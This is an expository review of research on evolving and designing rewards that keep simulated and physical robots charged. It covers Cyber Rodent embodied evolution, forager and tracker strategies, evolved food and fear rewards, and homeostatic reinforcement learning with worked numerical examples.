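Elfwing's group first used virtual agents in *Biologically inspired embodied evolution of survival* (2005). The agents had learned to forage and mate in advance, and evolution did not alter those skills. The genes set the weights of a small neural network that selected between the two behaviours based on the battery level and what the agent could see. The network also determined how long the agent stayed on a battery pack after catching one.

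Each agent's score was the number of packs it caught during its life. When two robots mated, they exchanged genes and scores, and each agent kept the genes of its best partner. An agent that mated often had more chances to spread its genes, although matings did not count toward its score.

Elfwing compared this with evolution under a central program that selected parents by the same score. The centrally selected robots caught more battery packs, while the others mated more. This is expected, because the central program rewarded only captures and a robot did not need to mate to become a parent.

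After 40 generations in simulation, Elfwing transferred the genes from this version to three real Cyber Rodent robots and continued evolution for about ten more generations. The average score rose significantly on all three. The rewards and basic skills were already in place, so the robots improved in when they foraged and how long they recharged.

### The later version had no score

Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2007), in *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, removed the score and let the robots learn their basic skills during their lives. (The journal *Adaptive Behavior* published the study in 2011.) The process worked as follows:

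1. Each virtual agent inherited genes for three things: the network that chose between foraging and mating, the shaping rewards for both behaviours, and learning settings such as the learning rate.
2. When its turn came, the agent took control of the robot without knowing how to forage or mate.
3. At each step, the network chose one of the behaviours. The agent improved it with Sarsa, using both the main reward and the inherited shaping reward.
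4. If the agent reached another robot and faced it, the two exchanged genes by infrared.
5. Each partner could then produce offspring in its own robot's subpopulation. The more charge it had at that moment, the more likely it was to do so.
6. The offspring formed the next generation, with small random changes to their genes. They did not inherit anything their parents had learned.

If the probability of producing offspring at each mating equals the battery level, an agent that mates six times at 80% charge can expect 4.8 offspring, while one that mates ten times at 30% can expect three. Foraging can therefore increase an agent's expected number of offspring, even though the battery packs it collects are not counted directly.

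Fitness here is implicit, but the designers still influenced the outcome. They decided that a well-charged robot should have more offspring, and they chose how steeply the probability of offspring rose with charge. They also kept the main rewards for catching a battery pack and mating. Evolution supplied the guidance that helped a robot earn those rewards sooner.

### What evolved in 40 generations

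According to Doya and Taniguchi, 40 generations of simulated evolution produced different reward functions for the sight of a battery pack and the sight of another robot's face. Each function assigned a value to every combination of distance and angle, so the robot got feedback as soon as it could see a target.

The figure in their article shows four evolved examples of each function, with labels that appear to give the average number of time steps the robots needed per capture or per mating. For foraging, the averages range only from 35 to 40 steps, or about nine seconds at Elfwing and Doya's 240 milliseconds per step. For mating, they range from 56 to 130 steps, or about 13 to 31 seconds. A mating partner moves and has to be facing the right way, while a battery pack stays still, so the quality of the shaping reward could matter more for mating. Elfwing also reports that the mating rewards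 differed between simulation runs.

Faster learning led to more offspring. In the 2014 study, which used the same method, robots that needed one fewer time step per mating had about one more offspring on average.

Evolution also changed how the robots learned. The temperature, which controls random exploration, quickly evolved to zero, so the robots always took the action with the highest estimate. Across the 20 simulation runs, populations that mated more evolved to pass less of each correction back to earlier actions. Elfwing's explanation is that a good shaping reward already gives feedback at each step, so the robot has less need to explore or to spread credit for a late reward.

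He connects this with the Baldwin effect, an idea from the 1890s that skills early generations must learn can gradually become innate. Wiewiora's result shows how this could happen here without learned skills passing into the genes. The inherited potentials act as starting estimates, and selection favours those closer to what a successful robot would eventually learn.

The new method performed about as well as evolution in which a central program chose the parents, and better in the early generations. This comparison tests how parents are selected, not how much the evolved rewards contributed to survival. Testing that would require letting the same robots learn with the capture and mating rewards alone, or with shaping rewards designed by a person, and comparing how long they kept running. Elfwing's summary of the results gives no such survival times.

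A companion study, *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning* (Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya, 2008), gives clearer evidence about learning speed. It used evolution to find shaping rewards and learning settings for the mountain-car task, a standard test in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The best solution improved early performance more than tenfold and reached reliable behaviour more than 60 times faster. The task involves no battery, and because the settings evolved together with the rewards, the rewards account for only part of the improvement.

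### From simulation to two real robots

Elfwing transferred rewards evolved in the version without a score to two physical Cyber Rodents, where they worked about as well as in simulation. In the companion study, a real robot also learned a foraging task with evolved rewards, and its performance did not differ significantly from that in simulation. Elfwing suggested that evolving rewards and learning settings together could help bridge the reality gap.

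However, the physical robots did not run the full process of learning, mating and evolving without a score. Elfwing calls hardware validation the main unrealized goal of his thesis. The obstacles were time and keeping the robots' real batteries charged for long enough. He wrote that the simplest solution would be to program the recharging by hand, citing the paper on the colony that ran for hours. He did not consider this ideal, since the robots were supposed to learn or evolve that ability themselves. The project was designing a second generation of robots whose batteries would be easier to monitor and recharge.

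So the evolved rewards helped real robots find battery packs, but managing the charge of a real battery remained unsolved.

### Would the evolved rewards work somewhere else?

The tests on real robots used the same environmental conditions as the simulation, so they tested transfer to hardware but not to a changed arena. The 2014 study used seven environments with 4 to 16 energy sources, but evolved separate populations for each. It therefore does not show how rewards that evolved where energy sources were plentiful would work where they were scarce.

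Moving the packs should again cause little trouble, because the evolved rewards also depended only on the distance and angle to a pack. An obstacle in front of the pack would be harder to handle, because a reward for getting closer would at first draw the robot straight into the obstacle. The robot could unlearn this, as its estimates would fall each time the approach failed, but without random exploration it might be slow to find a way round.

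### Letting evolution set the whole reward

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, gave evolution a larger role. Their agents were simulated circles in a walled arena with no designer-set reward for eating. Each agent inherited two numbers, which determined its reward at every step:

reward = w_food × food eaten + 0.01 × w_act × motor effort

The initial weights were close to zero, so the first agents had almost no preference for food. Every newborn started with a random neural network and learned to maximize whatever reward it had inherited, even if that reward was useless.

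Selection came only from birth and death. Agents with little energy were more likely to die, and those with plenty were more likely to reproduce. Driving used 0.002 to 0.003 units of energy per step and a food item supplied 1 unit, so one item fuelled roughly 330 to 500 steps of driving. A parent gave its child 40% of its energy and a slightly altered copy of its reward weights. A simulation of about ten million steps covered 300 to 400 generations and took 10 to 12 hours.

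A strong reward for food evolved in all five runs under the standard conditions. The reward for motor effort became slightly negative in three runs, which discourages wasted movement, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that a reward for moving helps newborns, which have not yet found any food to learn from. The same reward could later make a skilled forager waste energy.

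They then changed the arena or the location of the food and evolved new populations:

| Conditions | Reward for food | Reward for motor effort |
|---|---|---|
| Standard arena | Strongly positive | Strongly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger arena with the same food supply | Positive | Positive or negative, and slightly lower overall |
| Smaller arena with the same food supply | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
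| Food always near the centre | Almost nothing evolved | Almost nothing evolved |
| Food moving from corner to corner | Similar to the standard arena | Mostly negative in all five runs |

In the small arena, agents ate about 4.5 times as much per step as in the standard one. When food is that easy to find, an agent with a poor reward function survives almost as well as one with a good reward function, so selection only weakly favors better reward functions.

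The moving food is the closest match to a charger that changes location. It moved to the next corner each time the agents had eaten 1,000 items. Food was about as hard to get as in the standard arena, yet the agents' rewards more consistently favoured saving energy. Because these rewards evolved in an arena where the food moved, the result does not show whether rewards evolved in a stable arena would still work after the food moved.

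The evolved rewards for other foods were much less precise. When Kanagawa and Doya added a poor food with only a fifth of the normal energy, its reward ranged from negative to positive. When they added a poisonous food that cost energy, most runs evolved a positive reward for it. These agents survived because their reward for normal food was larger. The evolved rewards were good enough to sustain a population, but they did not accurately reflect what benefited the agent.

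The reward for food also stayed the same whether an agent was full or starving, unlike a reward for moving closer to a preferred battery level. The agent could still learn to behave differently when hungry, because its network received its energy level as an input.

The designers had to choose how harsh the world was, and they had little room for error. When movement used 50% more energy, the population died out in five of ten runs, and when it used twice as much, every population died out. With physical robots, extinction would mean that every robot had a flat battery, so a colony evolving its rewards this way would probably need generous supplies at the start or someone to rescue it.

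### Can evolution also supply a fear of danger?

A robot that runs out of power or falls down the stairs may get no chance to learn from the mistake. A negative reward for seeing danger could help it stay away. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators to their simulation to test whether such a reward would evolve. The prey now also inherited rewards for seeing predators and for seeing each other.

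Rewards for eating again became positive. In three of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, but in the other two it was positive. Prey in those two runs also had a strong positive reward for seeing each other, and Kanagawa and Doya suggest that staying in groups reduced each animal's need to flee.

In a single run, one family of prey formed larger groups, while another was more solitary and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. When predators had larger mouths and could catch prey more easily, the prey's fear and their attraction to other prey both became stronger.

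The prey did not evolve a fear of fixed pitfalls, although falling into one drained 10 units of energy and an agent typically needed 10 to 20 units to survive. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunting was important for the evolution of fear. The pitfalls may also have killed too few agents for a fear of them to evolve, since the population averaged 424 out of a maximum of 500. This suggests that evolution may not give robots a fear of every hazard that drains energy, particularly one they can usually survive.

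### When learning and evolution work against each other

Elfwing's results suggest that learning can help evolution. Van Diggelen (2026), in *Robots Need Some Education*, concludes that it can also cause problems when robots' bodies evolve as well as their controllers. Learning can push evolution towards simple designs that learn quickly. It can also widen the reality gap, because robots learn to exploit errors in the simulator and unrealistic designs then take over the population.

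The two findings are compatible. A Cyber Rodent had a fixed body and relearned its skills in the real world, so it could drop habits that only worked in simulation. A body that evolved to exploit a simulator cannot adapt this way. But favouring quick learners could be a problem even with fixed bodies. If each agent has only a few minutes to learn, selection favours rewards that help immediately, even if other rewards would produce a better forager after several hours.

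Learning also makes each evaluation slower, because every candidate needs time to practise. Van Diggelen developed a method that learned several basic ways of moving within 15 minutes, without prior knowledge of the robot's body. This is fast for learning from scratch, but at 15 minutes each, testing 100 candidates one at a time on a physical robot would take 25 hours per generation.

Evolution can also adjust drives that a designer has built in. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026), simulated evolution started from a hand-designed controller for e-pucks (small wheeled robots) in which hunger encouraged exploration with a weight of 0.6.

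Three separate runs lowered the weight linking hunger to exploration to 0.48, 0.13 and −0.19. In the run with the negative weight, hunger discouraged exploration, the opposite of what the designers had built in. The weight linking obstacle detection to avoidance also fell in each run, from 0.9 to between 0.53 and 0.79.

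## What happened when staying charged competed with reproducing?

A robot that evolves by exchanging genes with other robots must divide its time between collecting energy and finding partners. Elfwing and Doya studied this conflict in 2014 with simulated Cyber Rodents. Two types of robot evolved, sometimes in the same population. Foragers went for any battery pack they saw, while trackers with enough charge would ignore a pack to wait for a partner.

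### A pack or a partner

Elfwing and Doya put four robots at a time in an arena 2.5 metres square with 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 battery packs. Each pack reappeared somewhere else as soon as a robot caught it. They ran 70 evolutions of 1,000 generations each, ten at each density.

A robot could store 500 units of energy and was born with 400. It used 1 unit per time step and gained 100 from each pack. A full life lasted 1,200 steps, so a robot needed about eight packs to live that long. If its energy ran out, it died and could not mate again.

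Any two robots could mate if they were close and facing each other. The chance that a robot then reproduced was equal to its charge as a share of a full store. When it did reproduce, it had two offspring, usually one copied from each parent. The same rule applied to its partner, so over a lifetime a robot could expect

offspring = matings × (own charge + partner's charge)

with both charges averaged over its matings. A robot that mated 12 times at 80% charge, with partners at 80%, could expect 12 × 1.6, or about 19 offspring. It could have more by mating more often or by having more charge when it mated, but time spent waiting for a partner was time not spent catching packs.

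At every step, a small evolved network chose whether the robot would forage or try to mate. Its five inputs were a constant, the robot's own charge, and the nearness of the closest battery pack, tail-lamp and face. The robot tried to mate if the weighted sum of these inputs was above zero, and foraged otherwise. The robots learned how to do both during their lives.

Suppose a robot can see a pack and another robot's tail-lamp, but no face. With made-up weights, the total might be

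charge + 0.2 × nearness of pack + 0.3 × nearness of tail-lamp − 0.6

If both nearness values are 0.5, the total is above zero when the robot's charge is above 35%, and the robot waits behind the other one for it to turn around. If the pack is further away, with a nearness of 0.1, the robot waits only if its charge is above 43%. With other weights, the total might stay below zero even at full charge, and the robot would always go for the pack.

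### Foragers and trackers

Nearly all the evolved robots went for a battery pack if they saw only a pack, and tried to mate if they saw only another robot's face. They differed when they saw a pack and the back of another robot. Foragers took the pack, whatever their charge. Trackers waited for the other robot to turn around if their own charge was above a threshold, which depended on the distances to the pack and the other robot's tail-lamp.

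Of Elfwing and Doya's 70 populations, 33 consisted mainly of foragers, 28 mainly of trackers, and nine contained distinct groups of both. But at four of the seven densities, the population with the most offspring per robot was a mixed one.

The fittest of the mixed populations that evolved with four packs had 10 foragers and 70 trackers in its final generation. Over the last 20 generations, the foragers spent 78% of their lives foraging and almost none waiting, while the trackers spent 58% foraging and 22% waiting. The typical tracker would wait only when its charge was above about 40%.

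### Why neither type took over

If one type always had more offspring, it should eventually replace the other. To find out why this had not happened, Elfwing and Doya mixed foragers and trackers from this population in fixed proportions and counted their offspring, repeating the test 100 times for each mixture.

Both types did better with more trackers around, but the foragers gained much more. A forager on its way to a battery pack did not stop for a robot facing away from it, so two foragers often missed the chance to mate. A tracker adjusted its position until the forager turned around, so the forager could mate without having to wait. Foragers mated about 10 times in a population with no trackers and almost 13 times when seven robots in eight were trackers.

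Foragers mated at an average charge of 81%, and trackers at 77%. If their partners averaged 78%, a forager could expect 1.59 offspring per mating and a tracker 1.55. The table uses these values with made-up numbers of matings, chosen to be close to the measured numbers.

| Foragers in the population | Matings per forager | Offspring per forager | Matings per tracker | Offspring per tracker | Type that becomes more common |
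|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6 | 18.4 | 12.4 | 19.2 | Trackers |
| 25% | 12.3 | 19.6 | 12.6 | 19.5 | Neither, to any extent |
| 12.5% | 12.9 | 20.5 | 12.7 | 19.7 | Foragers |

Each type has the advantage when it is rarer than it is in the balanced mixture. In the real measurements, the two fitness curves crossed at about 25% foragers, or one forager in each group of four.

Selection towards this mixture is weak. In the bottom row of the table, a population with 10 foragers out of 80 would have only about 10.4 in the next generation on average. Chance can easily outweigh such a small advantage because the program picked each new generation at random from the available offspring. This may be why the evolved population ended with 12.5% foragers instead of 25%.

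The trackers in the final generation also fell into two groups. Elfwing and Doya counted 46 strong trackers, which almost always waited, and 24 weak trackers, which waited only when they were well charged and a pack was close. In further tests, mixtures of all three types were stable too.

However, these tests all used robots from a single population. If the same curves applied everywhere, a few trackers should have been able to spread through any population of foragers, yet 33 populations still consisted mainly of foragers after 1,000 generations. Perhaps suitable trackers never arose in those populations. A new tracker needs both the right network weights and inherited rewards that help it learn to wait effectively.

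The way the robots inherited their genes also helped keep the types distinct. Only five of a robot's 51 genes controlled the choice between foraging and mating, and offspring had less than a 1% chance of inheriting a mixture of these five from both parents. Elfwing and Doya say that more frequent mixing could have prevented separate types from evolving and persisting.

### How much charge is worth having?

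The trackers would have gained little charge by foraging more. Foragers spent 20 percentage points more of their lives foraging than trackers did, but had only four percentage points more charge when they mated. One likely reason is that their batteries were often nearly full. A forager at the average charge of 81% had about 405 units, so a 100-unit pack would have taken it past the 500-unit limit, and the excess would have been wasted.

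For a tracker that mates 12.6 times, four extra points of charge at every mating would add about half an offspring (12.6 × 0.04). One extra mating would add about one and a half. Waiting is therefore worth the lost charge if it brings one extra mating every three lifetimes.

Selection for reproduction favours keeping the battery at the charge that yields the most offspring, which may be lower than the robot could maintain. For example, populations made up only of foragers had the highest charge when mating but only about 16 offspring each, compared with about 20 in populations of trackers.

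The designers largely determined how much charge was worth keeping by choosing how the chance of reproducing depended on it. If every mating had produced offspring regardless of charge, a robot would have needed only enough energy to stay alive and keep mating. A rule that let only fully charged robots reproduce would have made waiting much less attractive.

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation of predators and prey, by contrast, prey needed 20 to 30 units of energy to reproduce, more than they needed to survive. Selection therefore favoured prey that kept eating after they had enough to survive.

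These results complicate a proposal to judge evolved robots by their ability to keep operating on a limited energy budget. In a population that evolves by reproducing, a robot that lasts longer without having more offspring gains no evolutionary advantage. The proposal comes from *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding Embodied Evolution* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues that much of the field relies too heavily on task scores. The proposed measure would make it easier to compare robots with different bodies, and it suits a robot whose owner wants it to last.

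### Other groups with no scored task

In their 2018 review, *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics*, Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto found several other studies that, like Elfwing and Doya's, had no user-defined task.

The best-known work is by Bredeche and Montanier, who used a method called mEDEA with groups of 20 and 4,000 robots. Each robot transmits its genes to others nearby. When its allotted time ends, it randomly picks one of the sets of genes it has received, changes it slightly and starts again. Genes spread if they make a robot meet many others, and a robot that has run out of energy cannot go looking for other robots. According to the review, this pressure from the environment was enough to produce self-sustaining behaviour. *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics* (2015) describes the result more cautiously, as maintaining "a certain level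 of adaptation".

Montanier and Bredeche later used groups of 100 robots, again without a task, and found that cooperation could evolve among robots with similar genes. Bredeche and colleagues conclude that such cooperation evolves easily, but that populations with genetically distinct types need very specific conditions. The 2014 mixed populations fit this pattern, because the five genes for choosing between foraging and mating were rarely mixed.

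Some versions of mEDEA do use a score. In *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018), robots gain energy by driving over tokens and lose it by moving and by communicating to spread their genes. Each robot compares its energy gains and losses with those of its neighbours, and the result affects which genes get copied. This directly rewards collecting energy, so a robot can benefit from collecting more than it needs to survive or meet others.

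Making robots use energy to live and mate may not be enough to sustain a population. In *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution*, Peterson, Srivastava and Prabhakar (2026) simulated four-legged robots that started with 100 units of energy, lost 5 per generation and used 10, 25 or 50 to mate. The robots could not collect energy, and they died when it ran out. In one set of experiments, they could mate only inside small circular zones, and each zone moved after a mating.

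With nine zones, the population died out in every run. With 17, it grew from 30 to the limit of 100 robots in 85% of runs. With 15 zones, the runs split almost evenly between the two outcomes, and no population settled at a size in between.

A shared food supply might have helped keep the population stable, because each robot would have had less to eat as numbers grew. Elfwing and Doya's robots collected energy, but their experiment did not test this effect, because the program kept the population at 80 by drawing 20 offspring for each of the four robots.

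### Artificial animals that pay for their offspring

In *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals*, Hahm (2025) made parents supply their offspring's energy. The simulated animals, called animats, lived in a walled world 256 metres square with 150 blocks of food. An animat lost 2.5 units of energy per second and died of old age after about 90 seconds. An animat with at least 100 units could clone itself, giving 50 units to its offspring. Two animats could also mate if both had enough energy and signalled at the same time.

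Each clone took 50 units from its parent, enough to keep an animat alive for 20 seconds. Whether cloning is worthwhile depends on the parent's age. An animat with 200 units and ten seconds left to live needs only 25 units for itself, so it can clone itself three times and still have 50 left. A young animat that did the same would have to find food within 20 seconds. Selection should favour animats that use their stored units to produce offspring when they are about to die of old age, because the units are of no other use to them by then.

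Unlike Elfwing and Doya, Hahm scored his animats. The score multiplied measures of how far an animat moved, how much it looked at food, how much it ate and how often it reproduced, so an animat that reproduced but never ate would score zero. A separate score rewarded unusual behaviour. Whenever the population fell below 50, the program added new animats, mostly descendants of earlier ones, favouring high scorers.

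Hahm measured how well the animats sustained themselves by the share of the population that other animats had produced without the program's help.

| Body, controller and world | Highest share born without help |
|---|---|
| Wheeled, with connections that changed during life, flat world | 57% |
| Wheeled, with fixed connections, flat world | 48% |
| Soft body, flat world | 26% |
| Jointed legs, flat world | 5% |
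| Wheeled, with fixed connections, uneven world of movable blocks | 10% |

Even the most successful animats, at their peak, relied on the program to supply 43% of their population. The longest unbroken line of natural births lasted about eight generations. Animats that acted at random did not sustain themselves at all, so the others had evolved something useful. But many that could eat and reproduce still had too few offspring to replace those that died.

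Hahm suspects that competition for food held the animats back. The best ones never ate much more than five blocks' worth in a lifetime, although they could finish a block in two seconds. He suggests testing this explanation in a larger world.

### Did the strategies work with more or fewer batteries?

Elfwing and Doya found that robots had more charge and more offspring when there were more battery packs, but they found no effect of pack density on which type evolved. Each population evolved at a single pack density, and they report no tests of evolved robots at a different one. The mixing experiments used robots that had evolved with four packs and changed only the proportions of the types.

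The types might cope differently with a shortage of packs. Weak trackers waited only when a pack was close, so they would probably wait less and forage more. Strong trackers waited in almost all conditions, so they would be more likely to run out of energy. Foragers would keep looking for packs but might meet fewer partners.

Most of the other studies also let populations evolve under each set of conditions. Bredeche and colleagues report that Steyven's group produced a range of behaviours by varying how much energy was available and how much each source was worth. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, prey that evolved with less food had a more negative reward for seeing each other. Hahm's animats evolved separately in the flat and uneven worlds.

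Elfwing and Doya could have tested other densities with the method they used for the mixtures. They would only have needed to put robots from the four-pack population in an arena with 16 packs, and robots from a 16-pack population in an arena with four, then count how many ran out of energy and how many offspring they had.

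## Can a built-in preference for a steady charge replace a designed recharging reward?

With a homeostatic reward, the designer chooses a preferred battery level, and the robot earns a reward when its charge moves closer to that level and a penalty when it moves away. The robot gets no separate reward for finding or touching the charger. A homeostatic reward depends on need, unlike the food reward that Kanagawa and Doya's simulated agents evolved, which stayed the same whether they were full or starving.

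### How the reward works

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull argued that animals learn to do whatever reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this idea into a reward that standard learning programs can use. They first define a drive, which measures how far the internal variables are from their preferred levels:

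D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of variable i, such as battery charge, and hᵢ* is its preferred level. The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the variables move away from their preferred levels. The reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

With a single variable, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is the squared deviation from the preferred level. Suppose a robot's preferred charge is 100 out of 100. Charging from 40 to 60 reduces the drive from 3,600 (60²) to 1,600 (40²), which gives a reward of 2,000. Charging from 80 to 100 reduces it from 400 to zero, which gives a reward of 400. Both add 20 units of charge, but the first gives five times the reward.

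In general, a robot that is d units below its preferred level and gains k units earns

d² − (d − k)² = 2dk − k²

The first term multiplies the deficit by the energy gained, much as Steels's Lego robots multiplied the blue light by their energy debt. The second term penalizes large overshoots. If the preferred level is 80, for example, charging from 80 to 100 earns −400. Keramati and Gutkin point out that earlier models, in which the reward grew with the deficit, had no such penalty.

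The squared drive also makes a robot cautious. Suppose its charge is 60 and its preferred level is 100. It can choose between a charger that always supplies 20 units and a faulty one that supplies 40 units half the time and nothing otherwise. The reliable charger gives a reward of 1,200, while the faulty one gives either 1,600 or nothing, an average of 800. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, an agent learned to prefer the less risky of two places, even though both supplied the same amount of energy on average.

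### Why future rewards have to count for less

A robot that drains its battery from 60 to 40 loses 2,000 points and earns them back by charging to 60 again. If future rewards counted as much as immediate ones, only the first and last battery levels would affect the total. The robot could stay nearly empty for hours and still recover the lost points by charging at the end.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting future rewards solves this problem. The behaviour that earns the most discounted reward is then also the one that keeps discounted deviations from the preferred level as small as possible. For a robot that runs indefinitely, the total reward works out as

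starting drive − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of all later drives

where γ is the discount rate. The robot cannot change its starting drive, so it can only improve the total by keeping later drives low. If γ is 0.99, it effectively pays 36 points for each step it spends 60 units below its preferred level, and 4 points for each step at 20 units below.

The rest of the homeostatic reward is a potential-based shaping reward whose potential is the negative of the drive, a connection that Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) also mention in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. The robot therefore cannot gain overall by repeatedly draining and refilling its battery, but it still gets immediate feedback for every unit of charge.

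### Other ways to reward recharging

The table compares this reward with some alternatives, assuming that the robot has no other reward.

| Reward | Failure it invites |
|---|---|
| 1 point for each contact with the charger | The robot drives on and off the charger, even with a full battery |
| 1 point for each unit of energy received | The robot wastes energy so that it can take in more |
| −1 point for running flat | The robot gets no feedback until its battery first runs flat, and may then learn never to leave the charger |
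| A penalty at every step equal to the drive | The robot may run flat early, because this ends the penalties |
| The fall in drive, with a preferred level of 100 | The robot charges fully and stays on the charger |

The first two rewards have no point at which the robot has had enough. An online essay, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that an agent with no built-in satiety pursues its objective indefinitely, often at the expense of everything else.

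A penalty for running flat has a different weakness when the robot also earns rewards for work. With a discount rate of 0.99, a one-point penalty 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of a point now, so the robot may keep working until it has too little charge to reach the charger.

The fourth and fifth rewards look similar but have different effects when the battery runs flat. If the robot pays a penalty at every step, it can avoid further penalties by ending the trial. If its reward is instead the fall in drive, running flat gives it the same total reward as staying at zero charge forever, so it gains nothing by ending the trial. This may help to explain why rewards based on the change in drive performed best when Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several homeostatic rewards from earlier studies in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*.

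However, a homeostatic reward does not make a robot leave the charger to work. If the preferred charge level is 100, leaving always lowers the reward. If it is 80, the reward favors stopping at 80, but also staying nearby to recharge.

The designer therefore has to reward the work too, or treat unfinished work as another need. For the robot that collects soda cans, the number of cans on the floor could be a second variable with a preferred level of zero. The penalty for staying on the charger would then grow as the cans piled up.

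A separate bonus for charging can undo some of the benefit. Suppose the preferred level is 80 and the designer adds 10 points for every unit of charge. Charging from 84 to 85 increases the drive by 9, so the robot still gains a point. The next unit increases it by 11, so a robot that considers only the immediate reward stops at 85. Keramati and Gutkin used a bonus of this kind to model overeating. Their simulated agent started 50 units below its preferred level and settled above it when its food carried a bonus.

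One simulation tested whether an agent has to come close to death to learn to avoid it. The agent started 30 units from its preferred level and moved one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it never went further than 40 units from that level. Every step away from the preferred level brought an immediate penalty, so the agent learned to turn back early.

A robot cannot rely on this protection. Keramati and Gutkin's agent could raise its level at any time, whereas a battery drains wherever the robot is and fills only at a charger. A robot that has not yet found the charger keeps receiving penalties, but they do not indicate the charger's direction.

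### Balancing the battery with other needs

*An Adaptive Robot Motivational System* (Konidaris and Barto, 2006) presents a reward framework for robots with several drives that may conflict. Such a robot needs a way to compare its drives. If its battery is 20 units low and its motor is 5 degrees too hot, the squared deviation is 400 for the battery and 25 for the motor, even though the motor may be the more urgent problem.

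Konidaris and Barto's framework keeps the drives on comparable levels and lets their priorities change during the robot's life. This could help a robot whose surroundings change, since a low battery is more urgent when chargers are scarce. The framework turns the drives into reward signals for use with existing methods of learning from several rewards. Konidaris and Barto illustrated its benefits with one experiment.

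In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, one need can also suppress another. Suppose n is 4 and m is 2, and the robot's battery is 20 units below its preferred level. If everything else is at its preferred level, a full recharge earns 400. If a second variable is 40 units away from its preferred level, the same recharge earns only 49:

√(20⁴ + 40⁴) − √(40⁴) ≈ 1,649 − 1,600 = 49

The reward therefore strongly favours dealing with the larger problem first. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to the way hunger suppresses sexual behaviour in animals. The plain sum of squares does not have this effect, because each variable contributes to the reward separately.

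The review *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* describes a simpler rule that some social robots use. A drive has no effect until it reaches a threshold, above which the robot's motivation is the drive plus a value for what it senses nearby. McFarland and Spier's rule combined a deficit with a cue in a similar way. If a robot multiplies the two, as Steels's did, an empty battery doesn't motivate it when no charger is in sight. A robot that adds them is still motivated to search when its battery is low.

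Each need can also have its own learner. Dulberg and colleagues did this in 2023 and had the learners compete to choose each action. According to Yoshida and colleagues, the results suggest that this makes learning more efficient in complex environments.

Temperature raises a further problem, because a squared drive penalizes a cool motor as much as a hot one. *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems* (Strannegård, Xu and colleagues, 2020) splits temperature into two variables for its simulated animals, one that falls when the body is too warm and another that falls when it is too cold. A designer who only wants to prevent overheating could keep just the first variable.

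Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, give a practical reason to include temperature. Under heavy loads, a four-legged robot's motors build up heat, which can trigger a protective shutdown. Qian and colleagues feed the motor temperatures into the walking controller and add rewards that discourage overheating. Their method doesn't address the battery's remaining charge.

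### Walking as a way to get food

In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk although its reward had no term for walking. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) gave the robot two invented nutrients to keep in balance. It had no battery, but the problem resembles keeping both charge and temperature within limits.

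The robot operated in a walled arena with ten red and ten blue food balls, each colour supplying a different nutrient. Both nutrient levels had a preferred value of 0, and the robot died if either left the range −1 to 1. Each level fell by 0.00015 per step and rose by 0.1 when the robot ate a ball of the matching colour. At 20 steps per second, a robot that started at 0 and ate nothing would die after about five and a half minutes.

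A neural network received the two nutrient levels, the positions of the robot's joints and the distances to nearby food, and it set the force at each of eight joints. The reward was

100 × fall in drive − small costs for tilting and effort

where the drive was the sum of the two squared nutrient levels. Eating a ball when its nutrient was at −0.5 earned 9 points before costs, while eating the same ball at 0 lost 1 point. The robot therefore gained from eating only when its level was below −0.05.

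Yoshida and colleagues did not reward steps, speed or getting closer to food. The robot still learned to walk, steer towards the balls and choose the colour it lacked. The penalty for tilting helped somewhat by encouraging the robot to stay upright.

Training took 500 rounds of up to 300,000 steps each, or about 87 days in total at the robot's normal speed. The simulator ran ten copies at once, but a single physical robot would have to practise for almost three months without stopping to charge, and someone would have to rescue it every time its battery ran flat.

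In their review, Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as showing that homeostatic rewards can work in real-world systems. The review does not describe the robot used or how it got its power.

### When the food or the preferences changed

After training, Yoshida and colleagues froze the network and gave every food ball, whatever its colour, the same mixture of the two nutrients. They tested mixtures from 20% to 80% red, with 20 runs of 8,000 steps for each.

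When the food was mostly red, the robots took in more of the red nutrient than Yoshida and colleagues had predicted. The researchers suspect that the robots were short of the blue nutrient and kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do in training. But with the 80% mixture, each blue ball supplied four times as much red nutrient as blue. The colour seems to have misled the robots, much as the misplaced lamp had misled the 1996 Khepera.

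Eating a blue ball now often increased the drive, so the homeostatic reward would have signaled this mistake, but the network was frozen and could not learn from it. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that future agents could first learn to walk and forage in a general environment and then keep learning from the same reward when conditions change.

They also changed how much each nutrient mattered, and trained a new agent for each setting. The weight on the blue nutrient ranged from 1 to 16 times the weight on the red. As the weight on blue rose, the agents let the red nutrient drift further from its preferred level.

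At a ratio of 16 to 1, a red level of 0.5 adds only as much to the drive as a blue level of 0.125, but the robot could still die if either level reached −1 or 1. Yoshida and colleagues left out the results of some tests because too few agents survived all 8,000 steps. Similarly, a designer who gives the battery a low weight could produce a robot that earns a good reward for most of its life and then runs out of charge.

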